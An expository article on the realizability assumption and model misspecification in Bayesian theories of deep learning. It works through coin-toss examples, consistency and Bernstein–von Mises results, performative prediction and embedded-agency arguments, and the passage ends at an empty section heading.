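# Model misspecification and the realizability assumption in Bayesian accounts of deep learning

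## What is the realizability assumption, and what does it give a Bayesian?

In Bayesian statistics and learning theory, realizability is the assumption that the true source of the data is among the hypotheses a learner considers and that the learner's prior does not rule it out. When no hypothesis equals the true source, statisticians call the model misspecified. Many of the theorems used to justify Bayesian inference as a theory of learning depend on some form of realizability. These include the results that a learner's beliefs converge to the truth as data accumulate and that a learner who claims 95% confidence is right about 95% of the time.

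The assumption matters for deep learning because researchers often explain neural networks in Bayesian terms. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and training changes the weights until the outputs fit a set of examples. Networks with enough weights to memorise every example often still predict well on new data, and Bayesian inference offers one account of why. But the theorems behind this account assume conditions that real data rarely meet. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, starts from the view that the probability model in a Bayesian analysis "almost never exactly represents how the data were generated", and adds that even very complex models may be misspecified.

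### Hypotheses, priors and forecasts

A hypothesis class is the set of probability models that a learner can choose among or average over. For a coin, a small class might hold three hypotheses, that the chance of heads is 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8. For a neural network, the class consists of all settings of the weights, since each setting assigns a probability to every possible output for a given input.

The prior is the weight each hypothesis carries before any data arrive. The likelihood is the probability that a hypothesis gives to the data that did arrive. Bayes' rule multiplies the two and rescales the products so that they sum to one, and the result is the posterior:

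$$\text{posterior}(h) = \frac{\text{prior}(h) \times \text{likelihood}(h)}{\text{sum of prior} \times \text{likelihood over all hypotheses}}$$

Suppose someone tosses the coin four times and gets heads, heads, heads, tails.

| Chance of heads | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.0064 | 0.0016 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.0625 | 0.0313 | 0.53 |
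| 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.1024 | 0.0256 | 0.44 |

The data favour the 0.8 coin, but the fair coin started with twice the weight and is still slightly ahead. To forecast the fifth toss, a Bayesian averages the three chances of heads with the posterior as weights, which gives 0.62. This average is the posterior predictive. Arbel, Pitas and colleagues (2023), in *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks*, write the same thing for a network with weights $w$ and training data $D$, where the sum becomes an integral because weights vary continuously:

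$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\, p(w \mid D)\, dw$$

The log loss of such a forecast is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. For the forecast of 0.62, the loss is 0.47 (in natural logarithms) if the fifth toss comes up heads and 0.98 if it comes up tails. A forecaster minimizes expected log loss by stating the true probabilities. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the extra expected log loss from forecasting with one distribution when the data come from another.

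$$\mathrm{KL}(P, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \log \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

If the coin really lands heads 70% of the time, forecasting with the 0.8 hypothesis instead of the true probability adds an average of 0.028 nats of log loss per toss. The fair-coin hypothesis adds 0.082 and the 0.2 hypothesis adds 0.58. The 0.8 hypothesis is therefore the best-in-class hypothesis, which statisticians also call pseudo-true. The class is misspecified because all three hypotheses, including the best one, are false.

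### Three forms of the assumption

Different authors mean different things by realizability. The simplest version is a condition on the model class alone. In Jewson's definition, a model with parameter $\theta$ is correctly specified if there is some value $\theta^*$ under which the model is exactly the distribution that produced the data. The three-coin class meets this condition if the real coin has a 0.8 chance of heads. The definition places no condition on the prior, but a learner with zero prior weight on 0.8 would never find it, because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood and the posterior weight would also be zero. A poor prior that gives the true value some weight is a milder fault than misspecification. Jewson notes that the prior's influence shrinks as data accumulate in models with finitely many parameters, while more data generally do not fix a misspecified model.

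A different form of the assumption requires only that the prior put mass near the truth. Suppose the class now contains every bias between 0 and 1, with a uniform prior. The value 0.7 has prior probability zero, as every single value does, but every interval around it has positive probability. Kleijn (2016), in *On the frequentist validity of Bayesian limits*, states the general condition, which goes back to Lorraine Schwartz in 1965: for every $\delta > 0$, the prior gives positive probability to the hypotheses whose KL divergence from the truth is below $\delta$.

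When the class is countable, meaning its members can be listed, the prior can give the true hypothesis a positive probability. Game theorists call this a grain of truth. In *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, Kalai and Lehrer (1993) studied players who meet in an endlessly repeated game and update their beliefs about each other's strategies. They proved that if each player gives positive probability to the strategy the opponent actually uses, the players come to predict the course of play accurately and end up in a Nash equilibrium, where no player gains by changing strategy alone.

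A grain of truth implies both of the weaker conditions, but they don't imply a grain of truth. The standard counterexample is a coin with a uniform prior on its bias. Sandroni (1995), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Convergence to Nash Equilibrium*, points out that a learner with this prior eventually forecasts the tosses precisely, even though it gave the true bias probability zero.

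A grain of truth is hard to guarantee in games. *Embedded World-Models*, an essay by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, treats realizability in ordinary machine learning as a technical convenience that may be unrealistic but is usually consistent, whereas in games the assumption can be inconsistent. A player computes a best strategy from a prior over the opponents' strategies, and that best strategy may lie outside the class the opponents consider. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) considers adding the missing strategy to the class with some prior weight, but this changes the prior and possibly the best strategy, so the new best strategy may also be missing. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) avoids this problem by constructing a class that contains every computable strategy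 together with the strategies that are optimal for a broad family of priors over the class itself.

Learning theorists use the word "realizable" in another sense. They call a problem realizable if some predictor in a given set has zero risk, meaning zero expected error on new data. In the agnostic setting, they drop this assumption and ask only that the learner come close to the best predictor in the set. Neither sense of "realizable" implies the other. If a coin is fair, a model class that contains the fair coin is realizable for a Bayesian, even though no predictor can call the tosses without error. A classifier that always gives the right label probability 0.9 makes no classification errors, but it is the wrong probability model if the label is certain.

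### What follows when the assumption holds

Posterior consistency means that the posterior concentrates around the truth as data accumulate. Joseph Doob proved the first general version in 1949. He showed that, for independent draws from one distribution and almost any reasonable space of hypotheses, the posterior is consistent for every truth outside a set to which the prior gives probability zero. That set can be large. *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem* (2018) repeats the standard example of a prior with all its weight on one point, which satisfies the theorem even though consistency fails everywhere else. With finitely many parameters and a spread-out prior, the exceptional set is small enough to ignore, but David Freedman showed in the 1960s that it can be very large with infinitely many. Kleijn recounts how such examples convinced many statisticians that Bayesian methods were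 unfit for problems with infinitely many parameters.

Schwartz's theorem removes this gap by requiring that the prior put mass near the truth in KL divergence, and that there be a sequence of statistical tests that, with enough data, can distinguish the truth from the hypotheses outside any given neighbourhood of it. Under these two conditions, the posterior probability of the neighbourhood tends to one. The advantage over Doob's theorem, according to *Asymptotic normality, concentration, and coverage of generalized posteriors* (2019), is that the guarantee holds at every point where the conditions hold, with no exceptional set. The KL condition is not necessary, though. Kleijn gives the example of data spread over an interval of known width and unknown position. Any two positions are infinitely far apart in KL divergence, because each allows outcomes that the other excludes, so no prior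 has mass near the truth in the required sense. The posterior still concentrates around the true position.

Merging of opinions concerns forecasts, and it means that a learner's probabilities for the whole future come to agree with the true ones. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved it in 1962. Write $P$ for the learner's probabilities over infinite sequences of observations and $Q$ for the true source. The condition is absolute continuity: any event to which $P$ gives probability zero must also have probability zero under $Q$. Pomatto, Al-Najjar and Sandroni (2014), in *Merging and testing opinions*, state the conclusion in terms of the largest disagreement over any event $E$, given the first $t$ observations:

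$$\sup_E \left| P(E \mid \text{first } t \text{ observations}) - Q(E \mid \text{first } t \text{ observations}) \right| \to 0$$

A grain of truth, meaning that the true hypothesis has prior weight $c > 0$, implies absolute continuity. In that case $P(E) \geq c\,Q(E)$ for every event $E$, so $P$ gives positive probability to every event that $Q$ does. Pomatto and colleagues show that absolute continuity is essentially necessary for the full conclusion.

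Sandroni works through a case where the full conclusion fails but short-run forecasts still become accurate. In a simplified version, a player believes that an opponent moves left with some fixed unknown chance, and has a uniform prior over that chance. The opponent in fact always moves left. Before round $t$ the player forecasts "left" with probability $t/(t+1)$, which is 0.5 at first and above 0.99 by round 100. But the prior probability of $T$ lefts in a row is $1/(T+1)$, which shrinks to zero as $T$ grows, so the player gives probability zero to "left forever". That remains true however many rounds the player sees, even as forecasts for the next round, or the next ten, become as accurate as one likes. This weaker kind of convergence is arguably enough for a system that predicts the next word.

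The interpretation of the theorem is also disputed. Pomatto and colleagues give two readings. In one, two people who start with compatible beliefs end in agreement, and in the other, $Q$ is the process that generates the data and the learner's forecasts become accurate. *Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction* (2023) objects that on a strictly Bayesian reading the theorem describes only what a person believes. Someone whose beliefs are $Q$ is certain that the two sets of forecasts will converge. Concluding that the forecasts become accurate about the world requires taking $Q$ as the actual source of the data, and absolute continuity is then an assumption about the world that the learner cannot check in advance.

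By the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, a Bayesian's uncertainty about the parameters matches, in large samples, the error rate a non-Bayesian statistician would calculate. *Bernstein - von Mises theorem and misspecified models* (Bochkina, 2022) sets out the standard version for a correctly specified model. The posterior approaches a normal distribution centred near the true parameter, with variance equal to the inverse of the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the data distinguish neighbouring parameter values. After 1,000 tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability 0.7, the posterior has a standard deviation of about 0.0145, so its central 95% interval extends about 0.028 either side of its centre. If many people repeated the experiment, about 95% of their intervals would contain 0.7.

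Realizability makes two quantities in this theorem equal: the average curvature of the log loss at the best parameter, and the variance of the loss's slope. The curvature alone sets the width of the posterior, but how much the estimates vary from one dataset to the next depends on both. When the model is misspecified, the two quantities generally differ, which is why, according to *Reliable Bayesian Inference in Misspecified Models* (2023), stated uncertainty is then not well calibrated in general. The theorem also needs regularity conditions that don't depend on whether the model is correct, including a single best parameter. Neural networks violate this condition even in a realizable problem, because swapping two hidden units along with their connections changes the weights but not the function.

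The fourth benefit, calibration on average over the prior, needs no large sample and follows almost directly from the definitions. If we draw a coin from the prior in the table, toss it four times, and repeat this many times, then among the runs that give heads, heads, heads, tails, 53% involve the fair coin and 62% give heads on the next toss. The posterior and its forecast match these frequencies exactly because the prior and likelihood together describe how the runs are generated. But this calibration holds only on average over the prior. If every run uses the 0.8 coin, none of them involves the fair coin, yet the posterior probability of the fair coin after those same tosses is still 0.53. For this guarantee, therefore, the class must contain the true hypothesis and the prior must match how often each hypothesis is true.

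### Four Bayesian pictures of deep learning

The most direct use of this theory is the literal Bayesian neural network. Its designer puts a prior on the weights, often a broad normal distribution, computes or approximates the posterior given the training data, and averages the forecasts of all settings, weighted by the posterior. Wilson (2019), in *The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning*, argues that averaging is especially useful here because very different settings fit the same data about equally well, and relying on one of them produces overconfidence. He states that such averaging assumes one setting of the weights is correct and includes the others only because the data have not yet identified it. If the true explanation is a combination of settings, the posterior may still collapse onto a single one, and forecasts can get worse as data accumulate. Wilson thinks the collapse is often desirable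 in a modern network because its class is so expressive. That is a judgement about how close the problem is to being realizable, which the theorems do not establish. Arbel and colleagues present well-calibrated uncertainty as a strength of the Bayesian approach, but the calibration results above support that only if the class and the prior fit the data.

Most practitioners never compute a posterior over weights. They train one network from a random start, and a second view treats this training as rough posterior inference. Wilson describes a single trained network as the crudest possible approximation, with all the posterior probability on one point. A deep ensemble averages the predictions of several networks that share an architecture but were trained from different random starts. It spreads the probability over several points, which can be viewed as samples from an approximate posterior.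 A stronger claim is that training reaches a given function about as often as sampling from the posterior would. This is a claim about optimisation, and one could settle it without knowing where the data came from. Realizability becomes relevant when someone goes on to argue that trained networks generalise *because* they resemble posterior samples. That argument needs a reason to think posterior samples generalise, and the classical reason is consistency.

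The Bayesian account of in-context learning places the inference after training, when the model reads its prompt. A language model is a network that predicts the next piece of a text, and it often performs a task better when the prompt contains a few worked examples, although its weights stay fixed. The hypotheses are tasks, or kinds of document, and the prior is the mixture of them in the training text. Given three English words with their French equivalents, the model behaves as if it had raised the probability that the document is a list of translations. Realizability here means that the task in the prompt was part of that mixture. The hypothesis class is therefore a set of tasks, whereas in the previous two cases it was a set of weight settings, so the same network could satisfy the assumption in one sense and violate it in the other.

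The last picture is Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction, an ideal that nobody can run. Its class is all computer programs that generate data, including programs with access to random numbers. The prior is defined by feeding coin flips to a universal computer as its program. A particular program of $k$ bits comes up with probability $2^{-k}$, so short programs get most of the weight and every computable source gets some. The grain of truth is therefore guaranteed if the world is computable. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* adds that, with a prior that favours simple and structured environments, the mixture converges quickly when the true environment is structured, which is roughly what people hope large networks do.

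AIXI is a theoretical agent that plans its actions using Solomonoff's prior, and MIRI's essay distinguishes results about its forecasts from results about its actions. Even without realizability, the total log loss of its forecasts can exceed that of any computable predictor by only a bounded amount. The optimality results for its actions all assume realizability. One supposes that the environment is drawn from Solomonoff's prior, which makes optimality true almost by definition. Another covers a variant of AIXI that acts on hypotheses drawn at random from its posterior, and it holds for environments that behave like some program with access to random numbers. AIXI is not such a program, because no computer can carry out its calculations, so a world that contains a second AIXI may lie outside the first one's hypothesis class.

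## In what ways do deployed networks violate the assumption?

A Bayesian forecast can be poor even when the hypothesis class is right. In *Generalized Variational Inference*, Knoblauch, Jewson and Damoulas (2019) list three conditions that justify the standard posterior. The prior must express the modeller's knowledge, the likelihood must match the data-generating process for some parameter value, and the modeller must have enough computing power to calculate the posterior exactly. Strictly speaking, misspecification means only that the likelihood condition fails.

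More data can correct a bad prior, but not a hypothesis class that excludes the true source. For example, a learner might consider every possible bias for a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, but start with a prior as strong as 100 earlier tosses with only 20 heads. The posterior mean is 0.65 after 700 heads in 1,000 tosses, and 0.70 after 70,000 heads in 100,000 tosses. If a machine that repeats its previous result 90% of the time replaces the coin, and all the learner's hypotheses treat tosses as independent, the posterior settles on a 0.5 chance of heads. The log loss is then 0.69 nats per toss, against 0.33 for the true source, and further tosses only make the learner more certain of 0.5. Inexact computation is a separate problem. A learner with the right class and prior might keep only the most probable hypothesis because averaging takes too much computation, and a better calculation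 would fix this without new data.

Real analyses have a fixed amount of data, and Knoblauch and colleagues point out that a bad enough prior can dominate any fixed amount. The danger is greatest for neural networks, which often have more weights than training examples, and whose designers pick default priors because nobody knows what an individual weight should be. With infinitely many parameters, even unlimited data may not correct a bad prior, as in Freedman's examples. Mildner, Giampouras and Damoulas (2025) note in *Rates of Convergence of Generalised Variational Inference Posteriors under Prior Misspecification* that this can happen even with natural choices of prior.

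### A fixed network in a larger world

The world that produces a language model's training text contains far more than the network can represent, and one such limit can be stated exactly. At each step the network reduces the text so far to a list of $D$ numbers, and an output layer converts the list into probabilities for $V$ tokens, which are words or pieces of words. As *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) explains, $V$ is usually much larger than $D$, so the layer cannot produce every distribution over the vocabulary. According to *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026), a table of the model's log-probabilities, with a row for each context and a column for each token, has rank at most $D+1$. This means that every row is a combination of the same $D+1$ rows, however the rest of the network is trained. Real language would need exactly this structure for the model class to contain the true source.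 Even with this restriction, a model with $D$ of at least 2 can still identify the most likely token and match its probability arbitrarily closely.

The rank limit may matter little in practice. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (Izzo, 2026) compares the forecasts of Pythia, a family of open language models with up to 12 billion parameters, with how often each token followed a given context in the training text. A learner with no restrictions would minimise its training loss by outputting those frequencies. The models matched them almost perfectly on 20% of a sample chosen to cover short and long, rare and common contexts, and missed them by widely varying amounts on the rest. Izzo then fitted a table, restricted only by the rank limit of the 2.8-billion-parameter model, to the frequencies for about 84,000 contexts. The table fitted far better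 than even the largest trained models, so the rank limit does not explain most of the gap, although Izzo leaves open whether this holds for many more contexts. The gap also does not measure how far the models are from the truth. If a sentence occurs once in the training text, the frequency of its last word is 1, and a model that gives other words some probability is probably closer to how people write.

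The universal approximation theorem says that neural networks can approximate any continuous function, as long as the networks may grow in complexity (Petersen, Raslan and Voigtlaender, 2018, *Topological properties of the set of functions generated by neural networks*). A version that Hornik proved in 1991 needs only one hidden layer, but *Nonclosedness of Sets of Neural Networks in Sobolev Spaces* (2020) notes that the number of hidden units must be free to grow without bound. The network size needed depends on the error tolerance, and in general no single size is sufficient for every tolerance. The theorem is therefore weaker than the common reply that a large enough network can represent anything.

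A ReLU unit outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive inputs through unchanged, so a network with one hidden layer of these units can represent only functions made of straight pieces joined at corners. Ten units can approximate the curve $y = x^2$ between 0 and 1 to within 1/400, and 100 units to within 1/40,000, but no finite number can match it exactly. A deployed network has a fixed number of units and stores each weight in a fixed number of bits, so it can represent only finitely many functions, whereas even a coin's bias can take infinitely many values.

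At a fixed size, there may not even be a closest network. Petersen and colleagues prove that the functions a fixed architecture can compute do not form a closed set, for all the activation functions in practical use and the usual measures of average distance. Networks of that size can therefore get arbitrarily close to some function that none of them computes. For example, two tanh units can compute $[\tanh(x+h) - \tanh(x)]/h$, which approaches the derivative of tanh as $h$ shrinks, but the weights of size $1/h$ grow without limit. Capping the size of the weights restores a closest network but reduces the set of functions the architecture can compute.

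The universal approximation theorem is also about functions, whereas a Bayesian hypothesis is a probability distribution. A network trained on squared error could compute the average outcome perfectly and still be misspecified, because minimising squared error assumes normally distributed noise with constant variance, and the real noise may be different. The theorem does support the claim that larger networks can come closer to the truth, which fits the steady improvements that scaling laws describe.

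### Convenient noise, repeated examples and changing data

Suppose a network predicts delivery times from distance alone. Deliveries to one street take about 20 minutes on dry days and about 40 on wet days, and half of all days are wet. The average is 30 minutes, so a normal noise model puts its highest density on a time that almost never occurs. *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying* (Tang, Sloman and Kaski, 2026) lists omitted variables and mistaken beliefs about the structure of errors among the common causes of misspecification. Here, omitting the weather makes the assumption of normal errors wrong. A model that allowed two peaks could represent the distribution correctly without information about rain.

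A normal noise model is also sensitive to outliers. An observation ten standard deviations from the prediction has a log-likelihood 50 nats lower than one exactly on it, so a few such observations can outweigh many ordinary ones. Under a Student's t distribution with four degrees of freedom and the same scale, the difference is about 8 nats. Jewson explains that removing one outlier, or slightly changing the tails of the model, can therefore greatly change the conclusions. The traditional remedy is a distribution with heavier tails, but statisticians have found regressions in which even Student's t tails are too light to keep outliers from affecting the results.

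Training usually adds up the losses on separate examples, which in Bayesian terms multiplies their likelihoods. This is correct only if the examples are independent given the weights. Pythia was trained on blocks of 2,048 tokens, so a long document became several blocks, whose losses were added as if the blocks were unrelated. Duplicated text causes a similar error. Izzo remarks that when a string of 20 or more tokens recurs in the corpus, it tends to be part of a longer duplicate. If 100 tosses of the 70% coin are each recorded ten times, a learner who takes them for 1,000 independent tosses reports a standard deviation of about 0.0145 instead of the correct 0.046. Over many repetitions, the learner's 95% intervals would contain the true bias only about 41% of the time. If some examples have more copies than others, as popular web pages do, the estimate also shifts towards them.

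Even if a model fits its training data well, the inputs it receives in use may be distributed differently, which statisticians call covariate shift when nothing else changes. Fit a straight line to $y = x^2$ with inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the best line is $y = x - 1/6$, with a mean squared error of 1/180. If the inputs cluster near 1 after deployment, the squared error is about 1/36, five times as large, although the curve is the same. A model class that contained the parabola would avoid this increase, given enough training data. Tang and colleagues prove a similar error bound, in which the squared worst-case error of the best hypothesis is multiplied by a factor for how much more common an input can be in use than in training.

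In other cases the relation between inputs and outcomes changes. A credit model fitted during a boom may give the right default rate for each income level until a recession changes those rates. If every hypothesis assumes a constant relation, none correctly describes the process that generated the data from both periods.

### Predictions that change what they predict

Deploying the model causes some of these changes. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it predicts. In their example, a bank predicts a high risk of default and so charges the applicant a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. They write $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ for the distribution of data that results from deploying a model with parameters $\theta$. This distribution can change with $\theta$, whereas standard learning theory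 assumes it is fixed.

They illustrate this with coins that carry a label $x$ of $+1$ or $-1$. The model forecasts a chance of heads of $1/2 + \theta x$, while the true chance is

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + (\mu + \varepsilon\theta)\,x,$$

where $\varepsilon$ measures how strongly outcomes follow forecasts. Let $\mu$ and $\varepsilon$ both be 0.2. Data from before deployment give $\theta = 0.2$, so the model forecasts 0.70 for coins labelled $+1$. Deploying it raises the true chance to 0.74. Retraining then gives a forecast of 0.74, which raises the true chance to 0.748, and the process converges to 0.75, where forecast and outcome agree. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable. It doesn't have the lowest possible loss, however. Under squared error the best choice is $\theta = \mu/(1-2\varepsilon) = 0.33$, which forecasts 0.83 when the true chance is 0.77. That forecast is wrong,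 but it makes the coins more predictable, and the gain outweighs the error.

The proof that retraining converges requires a smooth, strongly convex loss and data that change only moderately in response to the model. Neural network losses are not convex in the weights, so the theorem does not directly apply to them.

A prediction can also change people's behaviour in a way that makes it wrong. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a navigation app that predicts a traffic jam, which never forms because drivers avoid the road. The paper also studies job centres that send people with a high predicted risk of long-term unemployment to training programmes, which lower that risk if the training is effective. Its bounds, illustrated with German employment records, show that the more a model changes a population, the less reliably its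 owner can learn about that population from a sample.

Language models change the text that later models learn from, though estimates of how much depend on what people count. The company Graphite estimates that AI-generated articles have made up about half of new English-language articles since early 2025 (Axios, *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online*, 2026). The Pew Research Center found signs of AI authorship in around 10% of a random sample of all web pages in July 2026, and in more than a third of pages published since ChatGPT's release (The Next Web, *Pew says 10% of the web now shows signs of AI authorship*, 2026). Pew cautions that the higher figure covers only pages with a detectable date, which are not a random subset of the web.

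Human language may also be shifting. *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024) compares word use in podcasts with an estimate of how it would have developed without ChatGPT, and finds that several words the model favours became more common after its release. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) also finds a moderate rise in such words in unscripted speech, but no significant increase for "delve". It warns that nobody can definitively attribute the change to language models without a true comparison.

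A modeller who understands the response can sometimes include it in the hypotheses. In the coin example, a class that includes $\varepsilon$ as an unknown contains the truth. But in some situations, no definite forecast can be correct. MIRI's essay gives the example of someone mapping an unfinished road whose builders will see the map and build the road to contradict it. Randomised forecasts can avoid this problem, and the reflective oracles that Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein use in games rely on them.

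### Can a learner hold an exact model of its own world?

The road example is a special case of a broader argument by Demski and Garrabrant. A learner that is part of the world would have to include itself in any exact model of the world. Its model of itself would be as large as the whole learner, leaving no room for anything else. *Embedded Agency* (2019), their survey of these problems, concludes that the true universe is not in such a learner's hypothesis space, and that a number of theoretical guarantees fail as a result.

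This informal argument goes too far, because an exact description can be much smaller than the thing it describes. Self-reference need not lead to an infinite regress either. A quine, which is a program that prints its own source code, avoids the regress by storing a template and using it twice, once to build the program's instructions and once as text to quote. In a world with simple laws and a simple starting state, a learner could in principle hold a compressed description of everything else, leave a gap for the description itself, and fill the gap in the same way.

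A learner with $m$ bits of memory has at most $2^m$ states. If the rest of the world has $2^n$ possible states and $n$ is larger than $m$, the learner cannot have a different state for each of them. Compression does not help in general, since no code can shorten more than about one in 1,000 strings of a given length by more than ten bits. So no learner is guaranteed to be able to represent a world larger than itself. It might be able to represent one that is regular enough, but whether the actual world is that regular is a question about physics.

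The argument is also limited to hypotheses about the whole world. Someone forecasting coin tosses needs the right chance of heads, not a model of their own brain. An image classifier likewise needs only the distribution of labels given images. The argument is more relevant to a language model, because people write about almost everything, including the outputs of language models.

A learner can also have a correct description of the world without being able to compute its consequences. In MIRI's essay, Demski and Garrabrant accept that a learner might know the true physics and initial conditions but work out what follows only very roughly, which they call logical uncertainty. Bayes' rule does not account for this uncertainty, because it takes as given the probability that each hypothesis assigns to the data. Suppose a web page shows a number with several hundred digits, followed by its two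 prime factors. The rule that the factors are primes whose product is that number determines them completely. But nobody knows a fast way to factor such numbers on an ordinary computer, so a network that does a fixed amount of calculation per token must spread its probability over many possible digits. Its hypothesis class contains only the forecasts that its weights can produce with that amount of calculation, so it excludes the correct forecast even if the network can state the rule.

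## What does the posterior settle on when every hypothesis is false?

With enough data, the posterior usually settles on the best-in-class hypothesis, the one with the smallest KL divergence from the true source. Suppose again that a learner considers only coins with a 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8 chance of heads, and the real chance is 0.7. Each toss multiplies the odds of one hypothesis against another by the ratio of the probabilities they gave to the result. After $n$ tosses,

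$$\log \frac{\text{posterior}(h_1)}{\text{posterior}(h_2)} = \log \frac{\text{prior}(h_1)}{\text{prior}(h_2)} + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \frac{h_1(x_i)}{h_2(x_i)}$$

By the law of large numbers, the average term in the sum approaches its expected value under the true source $P$, which is $\mathrm{KL}(P, h_2) - \mathrm{KL}(P, h_1)$. This difference is positive whenever $h_1$ is closer to $P$, even if $h_1$ is false, so the odds in favour of $h_1$ grow exponentially while the contribution of the prior stays fixed.

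The difference between the 0.8 coin and the fair coin is 0.054 nats per toss. After 140 heads in 200 tosses, the 0.8 hypothesis leads by about 25,000 to 1, although the fair coin started with twice the prior weight. Luck matters more here than it would in a realizable problem. The fair coin is still ahead after 200 tosses in about 12% of runs, compared with fewer than one in 100,000 if the real chance of heads were 0.8.

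Comparing hypotheses in pairs is enough to show that the posterior concentrates on the closest member of a finite class, provided there is only one. Robert Berk proved a more general result in 1966, and Bas Kleijn and Aad van der Vaart extended it in 2006 to models with infinitely many parameters. These theorems usually assume independent data from one source and a prior that puts mass on hypotheses almost as close to the truth as the best one. They also need statistical tests that can separate the best hypothesis from all the clearly worse ones at once, since in a large class some bad hypothesis is more likely to fit the data well by chance. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, stress that these conditions are substantially stronger than the ones that suffice when the model is correct. If several hypotheses tie for closest,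 the posterior concentrates on the tied set but need not choose within it.

In 2012, Kleijn and van der Vaart also proved a version of the Bernstein–von Mises theorem for false models. Under this theorem, the posterior has a normal shape around the best parameter if the log loss is smooth there and curves upwards in every direction, the prior density is positive and continuous there, and the posterior concentrates fast enough. Neural networks generally fail the curvature condition because they are singular models.

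### Intervals of the wrong width

The best-in-class parameter sometimes has a useful meaning even when the model is false. Wu and Martin (2020), in *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference*, note that for a large family of standard models, the model's mean at this parameter equals the true mean of the data. Someone who fits a normal distribution to skewed data will therefore still find the right average, but may be wrong about how precisely the data determine it.

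Suppose the learner models measurements as normal with an unknown mean and a standard deviation of 1, while the true standard deviation is 2. With a flat prior and $n$ measurements, the 95% credible interval extends $1.96/\sqrt{n}$ on either side of the sample average, which varies between datasets with a standard deviation of $2/\sqrt{n}$. The interval therefore contains the true mean only when the sample average is within 0.98 standard deviations of it, which happens about 67% of the time. More data narrow the interval without raising this coverage. The coverage would be 16% if the true standard deviation were 10, and 99.99% if it were 0.5, because the interval would then be twice as wide as 95% coverage requires.

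In general, the mismatch arises because the average curvature of the log loss at the best parameter, $V$, no longer equals the variance of its slope, $\Lambda$. In large samples the posterior has covariance $V^{-1}/n$, but the best-fitting parameter varies from one dataset to the next with covariance

$$\frac{1}{n}\, V^{-1} \Lambda V^{-1}$$

Statisticians call this the sandwich covariance, because $\Lambda$ lies between two copies of $V^{-1}$. In the example, the log loss on a measurement $x$ is $(x-\mu)^2/2$ plus a constant. Its curvature is 1 and its slope, $\mu - x$, has variance 4, so the sandwich covariance is $4/n$, while the posterior variance is $1/n$. When $\Lambda = V$, the sandwich covariance reduces to $V^{-1}/n$.

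A common repair is to raise the likelihood in Bayes' rule to a power $\eta$, the tempering exponent. This multiplies the curvature by $\eta$, so an exponent of 1/4 gives the posterior the correct variance of $4/n$. Jewson points out that one exponent generally cannot correct several parameters at once. If one parameter needs an exponent of 1/4 and another needs 1, any choice leaves at least one interval wrong.

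The learner also has to choose $\eta$ without knowing the true source. Wu and Martin compared four methods on simulated data from linear and binary regressions. The method with the most reliable coverage resamples the data many times, counts how often the intervals contain the parameter that best fits the full dataset, and adjusts $\eta$ until that frequency matches the intended coverage. In some examples, the misspecification was too severe for any method to overcome.

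### Two equally bad coins

A tie for the best hypothesis can keep the posterior from settling at all. Suppose a learner gives equal prior weight to two hypotheses, that the chance of heads is 0.25 or 0.75, and the real coin is fair. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.75 by three, and each tail divides them by three, so the posterior odds are

$$3^{\,\text{heads} - \text{tails}}$$

The difference between heads and tails is a random walk. It returns to zero infinitely often, but its typical size grows with the square root of the number of tosses, to about 8 after 100 tosses and 80 after 10,000. A difference of 8 gives odds of 6,561 to 1. The posterior therefore puts nearly all its probability on one false hypothesis most of the time, but it keeps switching between the two forever. After 100 tosses, one hypothesis has a posterior probability above 99.8% in 62% of runs. If two people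 with this prior each toss the coin 100 times, they have about a one in five chance of ending up this certain of opposite answers.

Each hypothesis loses 0.837 nats per toss on average. A fixed equal average of their forecasts gives heads a probability of 0.5 and loses 0.693 nats per toss, which is optimal for a fair coin. The Bayesian makes this forecast on the first toss but then abandons it, because the weights in Bayes' rule represent uncertainty about which hypothesis is true. Over 10,000 tosses, the Bayesian's average loss is typically about 0.833 nats, almost as bad as using either hypothesis alone.

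Breaking the tie does not improve the forecasts. If the real chance of heads is 0.51, the 0.75 hypothesis is the best available, although it takes nearly 7,000 tosses before the posterior favours it in 95% of runs. As the posterior concentrates on that hypothesis, as the theorems predict, the loss approaches 0.826 nats per toss, compared with 0.693 for the equal average the learner used before the first toss.

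Grünwald and van Ommen discuss the same example with chances of 0.2 and 0.8. They connect it to the reconstruction of evolutionary trees from genetic data, where Bayesian programs often report implausibly high certainty. Ziheng Yang, who studied the effect in 2007 as the "fair balance paradox", conjectured that it explains this overconfidence.

In the coin example, adding every chance of heads between the two extremes solves the problem because the class then includes the fair coin. In general, though, filling the gaps between parameter values is not enough. A convex class, which contains every weighted average of its members' probability distributions, rules out the problem. In ordinary regression with normal noise, convexity would require the learner to allow noise drawn from a mixture of any number of normal distributions, which Grünwald and van Ommen consider impractical.

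### A regression that drifts towards complex models

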